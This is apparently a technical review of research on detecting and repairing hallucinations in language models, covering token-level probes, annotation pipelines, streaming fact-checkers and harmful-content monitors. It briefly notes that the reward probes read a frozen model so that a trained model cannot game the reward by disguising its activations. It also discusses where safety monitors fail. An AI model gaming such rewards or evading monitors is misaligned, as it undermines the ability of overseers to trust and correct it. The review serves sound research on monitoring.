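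The untrained model was poor at recovering from errors. It was tested on more than a million unsupported details and told each time that a grader had flagged one. It maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail. Most failures came after the model had agreed that something was wrong, so a low recovery rate can reflect missing knowledge as well as a tendency to maintain errors.

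The researchers improved the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Most of the reward came from two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the trained model to get a high reward by disguising its own activations. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the training also steered the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

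With the monitor running, and the best of 32 attempts chosen for each repair, the trained system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction did not come from repairing false claims:

| Source of the reduction | Points | Fewer false claims made? | Fewer false claims left standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims even without repairs | 10 | Yes | Yes |
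| Once repairs appear in an answer, the text after them contains fewer false claims | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs fix or withdraw claims already made, after allowing for errors they add | 13 | No | Yes |

The reduction is 45% by the every-statement standard, which counts every false claim an answer makes, and the full 58% by the final-text standard, which counts only those left uncorrected at the end. The 35 points are evidence that a correction can affect later statements as well as earlier ones. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted repairs make the model more cautious. Answers with repairs also contained about 7% fewer checkable details, so a small part of the improvement may come from saying less.

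When the researchers recorded the repairs without inserting them, the total reduction was 31%. The trained model itself accounted for 10 points of that, so the repairs must have accounted for about 21, compared with 13 in the main result. This makes sense because the model made more errors that needed repair when the corrections weren't inserted.

Even this system's monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations that the trained model wrote. Of the ones it caught, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. About a third of all the hallucinations were therefore fixed or retracted, and an early verdict of "false" would have remained correct for the other two-thirds.

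A whole answer is much less likely to recover than a single claim. If an answer contains k false claims and the model retracts each independently with probability r, the answer passes the final-text standard with probability rᵏ. At r = 0.53, the recall of the 70-billion-parameter Llama in Yang and Jia's test, an answer with one false claim passes about half the time, and one with 15, the average for the untrained Gemma, passes less than once in 10,000 times.

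## How are false details detected word by word?

The repair system of Prasad and colleagues needs a monitor that can find a false detail while the model is still writing. Training such a monitor requires many answers with a label on every token. Obeso and colleagues produced these labels automatically.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

A checker can look up a name, date or citation as soon as it appears in the answer. It can also copy that detail word for word, so the detail's label applies to exact tokens. A claim rewritten to stand alone no longer matches the original tokens.

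The researchers began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions requiring long factual answers. They added about ten times as many questions about specialised topics, notable people, research literature and court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent one. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each finished answer, copied out the details, searched the web and labelled each detail "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

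The last two labels both counted as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could be classed with an invented one. The researchers also discarded any detail they couldn't find word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally listed details that the answer didn't contain.

The researchers checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person independently looked up 50 details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could be between about 71% and 92%. The researchers also paraphrased Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. Claude found 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It missed the other 175 errors because it had not picked out those passages for checking.

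True details usually outnumber false ones, which raises the share of flags that are mistaken. At these error rates, in an answer with 50 true details and 15 false ones, Claude would flag about 12 of the false details and 8 of the true ones, so two in five flags would be mistaken. The rates may differ for errors that a model makes by itself, which are probably harder to check than errors planted in Wikipedia text.

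### A loss that needs only one suspicious token

The linear probe reads the list of activations hᵢ at token i, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes hᵢ as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Every token in a false detail has the label 1, and all other tokens have the label 0. This causes a problem with "born in 2002" when the true year is 2001. The words "born" and "in" have the label 1, although nothing is wrong with them. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

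L = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

BCE is the usual penalty for a predicted probability p, −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. The first sum covers tokens i, with a weight wᵢ of 10 inside a detail and 1 elsewhere. The second covers whole details s and uses only the highest score in each.

Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Before weighting, the token penalties are 3.00 + 3.00 + 2.30 + 0.11, about 8.4 in total, mostly because of low scores on words that are correct. The penalty for the whole detail is only 0.11, since one token has a high score. If the date were true, the same scores would give a penalty of 2.30 for the whole detail, so the probe has to give every token in a true detail a low score. The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learned from every token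 at first and later concentrated on the most informative token in each detail.

Prasad and colleagues instead use a probe that judges a detail from the activations across all of it, so it cannot judge "born in 2002" until the "02" appears.

### How well the probes work

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model that adjust its activations to make hallucinations easier to detect. They compared both versions against semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's possible continuations differ in meaning. For each detail in a long answer, they cut the text just before the detail, sampled ten continuations and grouped those that meant the same thing. The score is zero if all ten continuations are in one group and highest if each is in its own group.

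The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, solutions to problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The results on medicine and mathematics are the most encouraging, because the training data included neither test. But Claude labeled the long answers, so the first two rows measure agreement with an imperfect annotator. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the supported details in LongFact answers, the best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. At those rates, an answer with 50 true details and 15 false ones would get about 11 correct flags and 5 false alarms.

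Adapters can also change how the model writes. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred the answers written with adapters to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. When the researchers penalised changes to the model's token probabilities, that figure rose to 53%, while the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

A more complex probe may perform better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of labels to train a small neural network on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. They report an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. However, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the neural network caught only slightly more hallucinations than the linear probe (70% compared with 69%). Their accuracy figures match their AUCs to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of the columns.

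A probe trained on one model can detect errors in text written by other models. When Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on answers from four other models, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. The signal therefore can't depend mainly on the model that wrote the answer knowing that it is inventing something, so a flag from the probe is weak evidence of dishonesty.

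Asking the model was much less effective. When the researchers quoted a sentence from a long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers.

### Stopping at the first alarm

A program can act on these scores while the model writes. Obeso and colleagues tested a simple rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know". Per 100 questions, the rule changed the results for Llama 3.3 70B as follows, at a threshold of 0.5:

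| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the monitor | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The monitor removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. The share of attempted answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%. The researchers consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use.

The same rule would be much harder to use on long answers, because a single false alarm ends the answer. If each true detail has a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, an answer with 50 true details would finish only about once in 200 attempts. A program that flagged the detail and let the model continue would avoid this and allow for a correction.

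### The first token of a false detail

Some tokens in a false passage are easier to detect than others. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the words that the source documents didn't support. The marked passages had a median length of six to eight tokens. The researchers recomputed the token probabilities for answers from four Llama 2 and Mistral models, and measured the model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

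H = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers every token the model could have written next, and p is each token's probability. Entropy separated the first token of a false passage from ordinary tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, but the AUC was barely above 0.5 for later tokens in the same passage.

A made-up name shows why this might happen. If ten first tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. Once the model has written "Jon", it may give "athan" a probability of 0.99, and the entropy falls below 0.1. The model is much less uncertain about how to finish the name than about which name to choose.

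This seems to conflict with the example "born in 2002", where the error is in the last token. The difference may come from where the marked passage starts. Obeso and colleagues include the correct words "born in", while an annotator who marks only the unsupported words would start at the year, or even at its last digits. The researchers also used different signals, and Snel and Oh left open whether activations show the same pattern as entropy.

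The AUC of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy separates false details from true ones, because the comparison group contained all the unmarked tokens, including many predictable ones such as "of" and the ends of words. The first token of a true name can be hard to predict too, so a stricter test would compare the first tokens of false details with the first tokens of true ones. The AUC also varied widely from one answer to another.

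Another limitation is that a high entropy score means the model was likely to go wrong at a given point, not that it did. Entropy depends only on the probabilities before the model picks a token. If a model that has written "Her 1911 prize was for" is split evenly between "physics" and "chemistry", the score is the same whichever it writes. The semantic entropy test on long answers has the same limitation.

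### Larger detectors

A detector can also be a separate language model that reads the text and scores each token. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 solutions to mathematics problems. These detectors were meant to check finished solutions.

Four language models marked the errors in each solution. Only 64% of the passages they returned matched the original text exactly, so one of the four, o4-mini, repaired the quotations, which raised the share to 98%. The researchers then averaged the four sets of marks for each token, giving more weight to models whose marks had agreed with those of stronger models on a validation set. If the weighted average for a token was 0.7, the detector learned to predict 0.7 rather than a yes or no.

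They scored the detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged tokens that are really in an error, with recall R, the share of error tokens that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For solutions that contained errors, the 8-billion-parameter detector had an F1 of 0.64 to 0.69 and an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 across four mathematics tests. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size that had supplied some of the detector's training labels, had an F1 of only 0.51 to 0.56. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, and human raters gave the annotations for mathematics and science an average of 4.6 out of 5.

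The detector did worse on unfamiliar text. On the Math-500 test, its F1 was 0.65 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini, which had written the training examples, but 0.41 for solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two code tests, it scored 0.49 and 0.41, and these scores rose to 0.74 and 0.70 after the researchers added code to the training data.

Knowing where an error is may not be enough to fix it. When Min and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that its solution was wrong, it found the right answer within three attempts in 16.9% of cases. This rose to 19.9% when they marked the suspicious tokens, and to only 20.3% when they marked the reference errors.

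### Disagreement about which words are false

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-marked answers from six datasets into one test with 6,461 examples. The tasks include answering questions, writing biographies, summarising and translating. The detectors read the complete answer and compare it with a reference text, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of a streaming probe. The first two detectors in the table had been trained on RAGTruth, while GPT-5-mini was only prompted. The figures are F1 scores for the exact words.

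| Detector | RAGTruth questions | FAVABench | Mu-SHROOM | Average over all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Both trained detectors lost about half their score or more when tested on other sets of questions. The model trained on RAGTruth summaries, for instance, kept predicting the low rate of hallucinations in its training data, even on collections where hallucinations were much more common.

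The averages are also low because of disagreement about where false passages start and end. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 75% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked, but it often flagged many more or many fewer words than they had. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), which extends such detectors to code and the output of software tools, scores overlap by character, so a flag on half a passage earns partial credit.

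Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them, or about 16% of all the marked passages, to mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, and two models from the same company may overlook the same errors.

People also disagree about which words are false. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two people marked the false words in 100 long answers. They agreed on about 80% of the characters, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because most text is unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

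### What a flag means in the Curie answer

The error in "Her 1911 prize was for physics" can't be clearly assigned to one word. Changing "physics" to "chemistry" would make the sentence true, but so would changing "1911" to "1903". Each year and science is real, and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that labels for single details fit such errors badly. Their annotator sometimes marked a longer phrase instead, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

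Their instructions list dates among the things to check, but not fields of study, so Claude might well mark "1911". The probe would then learn to flag "Her 1911", before the answer contained anything false about the prize. Rykov and colleagues avoid this by building up each fact in steps and flagging the words added at the first unsupported step. Their method could accept that Curie won a prize in 1911, reject that it was for physics, and flag only "physics", but it needs the whole sentence first.

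The instructions that Obeso and colleagues gave to Claude contain no rule for a detail that the answer later corrects, denies or attributes to someone else. The closest guidance is that a detail must be "correct in the context of the sentence and the instruction". This has different consequences for the three cases:

- **Correction.** The sentence about physics is false by itself, and the correction comes in the next one. Read literally, the guidance makes the detail a hallucination, as the every-statement standard would. But Claude sees the complete answer, and nothing stops it from excusing an error that the answer goes on to correct.
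- **Denial.** In "Her 1911 prize was not for physics", the word "physics" is correct in context. The word "not" comes first, so a probe can take it into account.
- **Attribution.** "She discovered radioactivity, people often say, but Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896" is accurate as a whole sentence, so no detail in it should get a flag. However, a probe has to score "radioactivity" before the attribution appears.

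The last case limits what any probe can learn from such labels. Suppose the training data contain the prefix "She discovered radioactivity" ten times. In seven answers the sentence ends there and the label is 1, and in the other three an attribution follows and the label is 0. The activations are identical, so the probe must give all ten the same score, p. The average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The score therefore predicts how the sentence will end, although it is meant to judge a word already written.

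Min and colleagues set stricter rules for mathematics. Their annotators must mark every separate error, with no exception for errors that are corrected later in the solution. A solution that reaches the right answer after a corrected error would therefore still contain marked tokens. Rykov and colleagues work mainly sentence by sentence and acknowledge that their system only partly handles attributions that extend across sentences.

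A flag from these detectors therefore marks a doubtful word, not necessarily a false assertion. In one of Obeso and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 70B, with adapters trained under little restraint, named the wrong referee for a match and immediately added "but I cannot confirm this". The name is wrong and should be flagged, but the full sentence is more cautious than the name alone suggests. A monitor could handle such cases by holding each flag until the sentence ends and then checking what the sentence asserts. In the Curie answer, this would clear a flag on "radioactivity" and keep one on "physics". However, the reader would see each sentence before any warning appeared.

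## How much does seeing the rest of the answer improve the verdict?

A monitor that waits for more text before judging a word should make fewer mistakes, but how many fewer depends on why the later text helps. Sometimes the later text only adds evidence about a claim that was already true or false. For example, if "Her 1911 prize was for physics" is followed by "She shared it with her husband," a checker has another sign that the writer has confused her two prizes, but the claim about physics was already false. At other times, the later text changes whether the answer meets the final-text standard. If the next sentence is instead "Correction: it was for chemistry," it withdraws the claim, and an answer that was failing the standard now meets it.

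When the verdict is about the whole answer, it can also depend on later text, because the words that make the answer right or wrong may not have been written yet.

### Before the first word

Some detectors use only the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activations after it read a question but before it wrote anything. They trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence.

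The detector in *HalluTracer* reads the last token of the prompt. It has a probe at each of the model's m layers, and its forecast is the plain average of their scores:

L̄ = (L₀ + L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁) / m

On TruthfulQA, the detector that reads only the prompt had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.81 across six models, well above that of HalluGuard, which reads the complete response. SIVR-PD, another detector, adapted to read the same point in the prompt, scored between 0.70 and 0.81. The choice of method can therefore matter more than whether the detector reads the answer, so a fair test of whether later text helps has to keep the method the same. The first detector scored higher on three other benchmarks, from 0.81 to 0.99, but their prompts already contained the statement to be judged.

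A forecast made from the question alone may reflect only how hard the question is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from a set of premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success under new conditions better than any probe that read the model's activations before the answer began.

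Simple measures also did well once the answer was complete. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features such as length and format reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict labels, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions. Seeing the end of the text helps a great deal with these failures, because a reader can't tell that an answer is a fragment until it stops.

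### From the question to the full answer

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors of the same kind that are given either the question alone or the question and the answer. Each detector is a small neural network that uses activations from one middle layer to estimate whether the finished answer will be correct. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. The table shows how the AUC changed when the answer was included.

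| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.83 |

Adding the answer improved the score in all twelve cases, raising the average from 0.81 to 0.85. Guessing would score 0.5, so the question alone provided about seven-eighths of the detector's advantage over guessing. One reason may be that the detector, as Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge, picks up uncertainty, and a model's uncertainty about a trivia question is mostly present before the model starts to answer. The detector can't pick up errors that the model learned from bad training data or made through faulty reasoning.

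More text does not help every detector. HaloScope, an older method in the same comparison, did worse with the answer than with the question in six of the twelve cases. However, two of its scores are identical for Qwen and Gemma, which suggests a copying error.

The researchers also tested a detector on partial answers. They trained it on Qwen's complete answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that often require multi-step reasoning, then ran it on the first 5% of each answer's tokens and on progressively longer portions. The AUC rose steadily, by 4.9 points in total. If the curve ends at the 0.87 in the table, it starts at about 0.82, the same as the question-only detector's score. The opening tokens therefore seem to have added almost nothing, although a detector trained on short prefixes might have made better use of them. During live monitoring, it would also be impossible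 to tell which point on the curve applies, because the answer's full length is unknown until it ends.

Since the labels describe the finished answer, every score on this curve except the last is a forecast. Even a perfect forecaster could not reach an AUC of 1 while the outcome was open. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A detector that knew these probabilities exactly would rank a right answer above a wrong one with probability

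0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

where the second term counts ties as half. After the answer ends, a detector that knew the facts could score 1. Part of any gain from later text may therefore come from the model settling on an answer, and not from the detector learning more about words already written. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Reading forwards and backwards

Isolating the effect of later text requires fixed labels. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) used the finished, human-marked answers in RAGTruth. Each word has the same label whichever way a detector reads the answer, so the comparison measures only how well the detector can infer that label from the surrounding text.

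Itkin described each word with 33 numbers, such as its length, whether it appears in the source and how unlikely it is according to a small language model. The main detector is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. One version reads from the start, another from the end, and a third combines both directions.

| How the detector reads the answer | AUC |
|---|---|
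| Each word by itself, with a weighted sum | 0.730 |
| Each word by itself, with a neural network | 0.765 |
| Both directions, with the words shuffled | 0.791 |
| Forwards | 0.802 |
| Backwards | 0.817 |
| Both directions | 0.840 |

Neighbouring words help because false words come in runs. Snel and Oh found that a model's uncertainty reveals the first token of a false passage but barely helps with the rest, so a detector needs some way to use evidence from earlier tokens when judging later ones. If it also reads backwards, it can use a clear error to judge the doubtful words before it. But the backward version also wrongly gave higher scores to words just before a false passage began.

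Itkin measured how much the neighbours could reveal by using entropy. For a label that is "false" with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 if the label is certain and 1 if it is a coin toss. Just under 6% of the words are false, so a label has an entropy of 0.318 bits when nothing else is known. The word after a false word is false 90.2% of the time, while the word after a true one is false only 0.6% of the time. Knowing the previous label therefore reduces the entropy to

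0.942 × H(0.006) + 0.058 × H(0.098) ≈ 0.077 bits

Knowing both the previous and next labels reduces the uncertainty about a word's label to 0.029 bits. The previous label alone removes 76% of the uncertainty, and the two together remove 91%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is at the edges of false passages. By these rates, a word between a true word and a false one is still almost equally likely to be true or false.

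These figures show how false words cluster, but they rely on the true labels of the neighbouring words, which no detector has. A detector that is unsure about one word is also often unsure about the next. The actual gain from reading in both directions instead of only forwards was 3.8 points of AUC.

The forward version already uses some later text, so even that figure does not measure the benefit of waiting for it. Seven of the version's 33 features come from a model that compares each whole sentence with the source. Every word in the sentence receives the result, so the "Her" in "Her 1911 prize was for physics" would have a score that depends on "physics". Another feature is the word's position as a fraction of the answer's length, which is unknown until the answer is complete. Another gives the word's position relative to its sentence, and probably requires the sentence's length.

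The score of 0.802 therefore doesn't measure performance in live monitoring. A forward detector without these features might do worse, in which case later text would add more than 3.8 points. The loss might be small, since the two-way version scored 0.832 with only the text features and 0.845 with all features in a single training run. But the text features include the two positions, and Itkin reports no forward version with only the text features.

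Several features are running averages over earlier words, so the backward version has information from both sides of each word. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that later text is more informative than earlier text. Itkin similarly explains the higher score by suggesting that the running averages make reading forwards partly redundant.

A monitor may get most of the benefit without waiting long. A network that looked only at nearby words scored 0.813, three-quarters of the way from the weighted sum's score to the two-way version's. But it used the same whole-sentence features, so this result supports waiting until the end of a sentence more than waiting for a few words.

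### Guessing the next sentence

A detector can also invent some later text. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes a method for judging a sentence when the model that wrote it is unavailable. A second language model, the detector, works as follows:

1. It reads the question, the earlier text and the sentence, and writes four possible next sentences.
2. It judges the original sentence four times, each time with one of the guesses in its prompt.
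3. Each judgment scores 1 for accurate, 0 for hallucinated and 0.5 for unclear, and the average is the final score.

The researchers added this step to two existing methods of judging a sentence and one of their own. Of the existing methods, SelfCheckGPT compares the sentence with alternative versions of the answer, and the self-contradiction method compares it with alternative versions of the sentence. The researchers' own method asks the detector directly whether the sentence is accurate. The table gives AUCs without and with the guesses, averaged over six datasets.

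| Detector | Direct question | SelfCheckGPT | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.689 → 0.711 | 0.735 → 0.748 | 0.657 → 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.599 → 0.632 | 0.694 → 0.724 | 0.654 → 0.677 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.674 → 0.694 | 0.667 → 0.673 | 0.549 → 0.608 |

Guessing the rest of the answer improves the verdict by 0.6 to 5.9 points. The detector makes these guesses from the text it already has, so none of the gain comes from the answer's real ending. The guesses help because false sentences tend to be followed by more false sentences, which the detector may find easier to recognise. The researchers found this correlation in all their datasets, but they don't claim that one error causes the next. They also checked whether any extra sampling would have helped as much. On one dataset, a mixture of guesses and alternative answers worked better than the same total number of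 alternative answers alone.

The label of the original sentence never changes in these tests, so they measure only what the extra text reveals. The same is true of a smaller experiment that used the actual next sentences, which were available for one dataset. Detection improved as the researchers supplied more of these sentences. Guessed sentences also improved detection with Llama and Gemma, but not clearly with Qwen, whose guesses were often repetitive or generic, such as "Sure!". The researchers concluded that the real text is preferable when it exists.

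Real text can also contain retractions, for which fixed labels work poorly. "Correction: it was for chemistry" is strong evidence that "physics" was false, but it also withdraws the claim. A detector that treats later text only as evidence would become more confident in flagging the error just when the text corrects it. This is right under the every-statement standard but wrong under the final-text standard.

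The recovery rate measures this second effect. In Yang and Jia's test, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers about birthplaces. An early prediction that those answers would stand could have been corrected only by reading the later text. An AUC based on fixed labels would not show this improvement.

### Harmful content as a comparison

Harmful content, like falsehood, may need to be detected before a response ends. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well detectors trained on complete responses judge partial ones. The researchers collected about 29,000 labelled responses and trained the detectors on four-fifths of them. They then ran the detectors on every prefix of each test response and counted a response as harmful once enough of its prefixes had been flagged. They also trained a streaming monitor with labels on individual tokens. The table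 gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Trained and tested on full responses | The same detector on prefixes | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.979 |
| 7 billion | 0.928 | 0.786 | 0.975 |

Missing information can't fully explain the losses in the middle column, because the last prefix is the complete response. The problem is that an early alarm stands even if the rest of the response shows it was wrong. When it read prefixes, the 7-billion-parameter detector caught 98% of harmful responses but cleared only 63% of harmless ones, down from 93%.

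The detector may have been reacting largely to the prompt. Nearly all the harmful responses in the dataset answer harmful prompts, but so do 37% of the harmless ones, including refusals. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch about 99% of the harmful responses and leave about 63% of the harmless ones unflagged, which almost exactly matches this detector's results.

Li and colleagues closed the gap by training the monitor on tokens and whole responses together. If c is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and t is the highest score of any token in it, one part of the training penalty is

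L_logic = −ln(1 − c + ct)

When the monitor scores the full response as likely harmful (c = 0.9) but scores no token as likely harmful (t = 0.2), the penalty is 1.27. If t rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This pushes the token scores to agree with a judgment that uses the full text. On average, the monitor flagged a harmful response after only 18% of it.

Later text can change how these responses are labeled, because the label covers the whole response. In one example, a response begins by saying that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a guide to poaching. The opening is harmless by itself, so flagging it at that point would be a prediction about the text that follows.

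Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, instead label each prefix as safe, uncertain or unsafe based on what it contains so far, so the label can change as the response grows. Adding partial responses to the training data raised the share of unsafe responses that their monitor caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one test and from 67% to 90% on another. Some of this gain could come from a lower threshold for raising the alarm. They argue that the threshold doesn't explain all of it, because the monitor also caught more after four sentences, but they don't report how many false alarms the version trained without partial responses raised.

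In tests by Yu and colleagues, the main weakness of other monitors was false alarms. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.95 on complete responses from the team's own dataset, which includes the private reasoning before an answer. But when it read the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of safe responses at some point. Yu and colleagues' monitor had an average false-alarm rate of 7.4% across five datasets.

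Training on partial answers may help less with detecting false claims than with detecting harmful responses. Dangerous instructions usually remain dangerous whatever the response adds later, so an early verdict that the response is harmful seldom needs to be reversed. A harmful response can also often be predicted from the request, whereas nothing in a question about Marie Curie suggests that the answer will confuse her two prizes.

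## Can claims be checked against evidence while an answer is still being produced?

A monitor doesn't need to predict that an answer will confuse Marie Curie's two prizes if it can look up each claim as the model makes it. Probes rely on the model's own activations, but a streaming fact-checker compares the text with outside evidence, such as a web page or a document. It works in a loop:

1. Wait until the model has finished a unit of text, such as a clause or a sentence.
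2. Decide whether the unit contains a claim that evidence could confirm or refute. If it doesn't, return to step 1.
3. Rewrite the claim to stand alone, and search for evidence.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
5. Let the model continue, replace the unit, or wait for more text before acting.

### Choosing the unit

The unit in step 1 determines which mistakes the checker makes. On the Curie answer, each choice causes a different problem:

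| Unit | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | "Her 1911 prize" | There is no claim to check yet |
| Clause | "She discovered radioactivity" | The checker refutes something the writer never asserts |
| Sentence | "Her 1911 prize was for physics." | The verdict is right, but the correction comes in the next sentence |
| Two sentences | The first and second sentences together | The correction falls in the next pair |

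Checking every three words would take about 15 checks to cover six claims. A checker that rewrites errors clause by clause could do more damage, because it might replace "She discovered radioactivity" before the model could add "people often say". Larger units help only if they keep a claim and its correction together. Fixed pairs of sentences would separate "physics" from its correction, so a checker would have to recheck each sentence when the next one arrived.

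*RH-RAG*, a system for writing long documents, checks a whole section at a time. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes how it splits the section into claims, searches for evidence on each and calculates

coverage = (supported claims) / (all claims)

It accepts the section if the coverage reaches a threshold, and otherwise searches again and revises the section. Five of the six claims in the Curie answer are true, so the answer would pass a threshold of 80% and the system would keep the false sentence about physics.

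Another approach is to make the model write in units that are easy to check. In *SAFE* (2026), a model answers questions that require several steps of reasoning, and each step must match a single fact in the evidence. A verifier labels each step, explains any error and suggests a correction, and the model continues from the corrected text. This avoids checking a claim before it is complete, but ordinary answers aren't divided so neatly into steps.

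### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Ko and colleagues built Streaming-VR, a system that checks an answer one sentence at a time. A small language model, the verifier, labels each new sentence true or false, and a second model, the refiner, rewrites the false ones. The researchers compared this with waiting for the full answer and rewriting all of it if any sentence was false.

The main test used 948 ambiguous questions from a dataset called ASQA, each with several right answers. The score, out of 100, measures how well a question-answering model can find those right answers in the text. In the table, Mistral 7B was the verifier and GPT-4o was the refiner, and the answering model had no reference passages.

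| Model that wrote the answer | No checking | Check the full answer | Check each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

The final scores are almost the same whichever model wrote the answer, so they depend mostly on the refiner. GPT-4o's own answers got worse, which the researchers attribute to over-correction. Asking GPT-4o the question directly would have given better answers than using it to repair a smaller model's, though it may have cost more. When the answering models had five relevant passages to read, checking each sentence added only 2.5 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Llama. On a second dataset, QuoteSum, with five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Llama and fell by 2.9 for Mistral.

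Checking by sentence did save time. Let t_v be the time for one verification, t_r the time the refiner needs per token, and N the number of sentences. If the refiner writes T_F tokens when it replaces full answers and T_S when it replaces single sentences, the two methods take

full answer: t_v + T_F × t_r

each sentence: N × t_v + T_S × t_r

Checking by sentence is therefore faster if the N − 1 extra verifications take less time than the refiner would need to write T_F − T_S more tokens. For Llama's answers without passages, T_F was 117 and T_S was 64. The measured time per question was 5.98 seconds for full answers and 3.07 seconds for single sentences.

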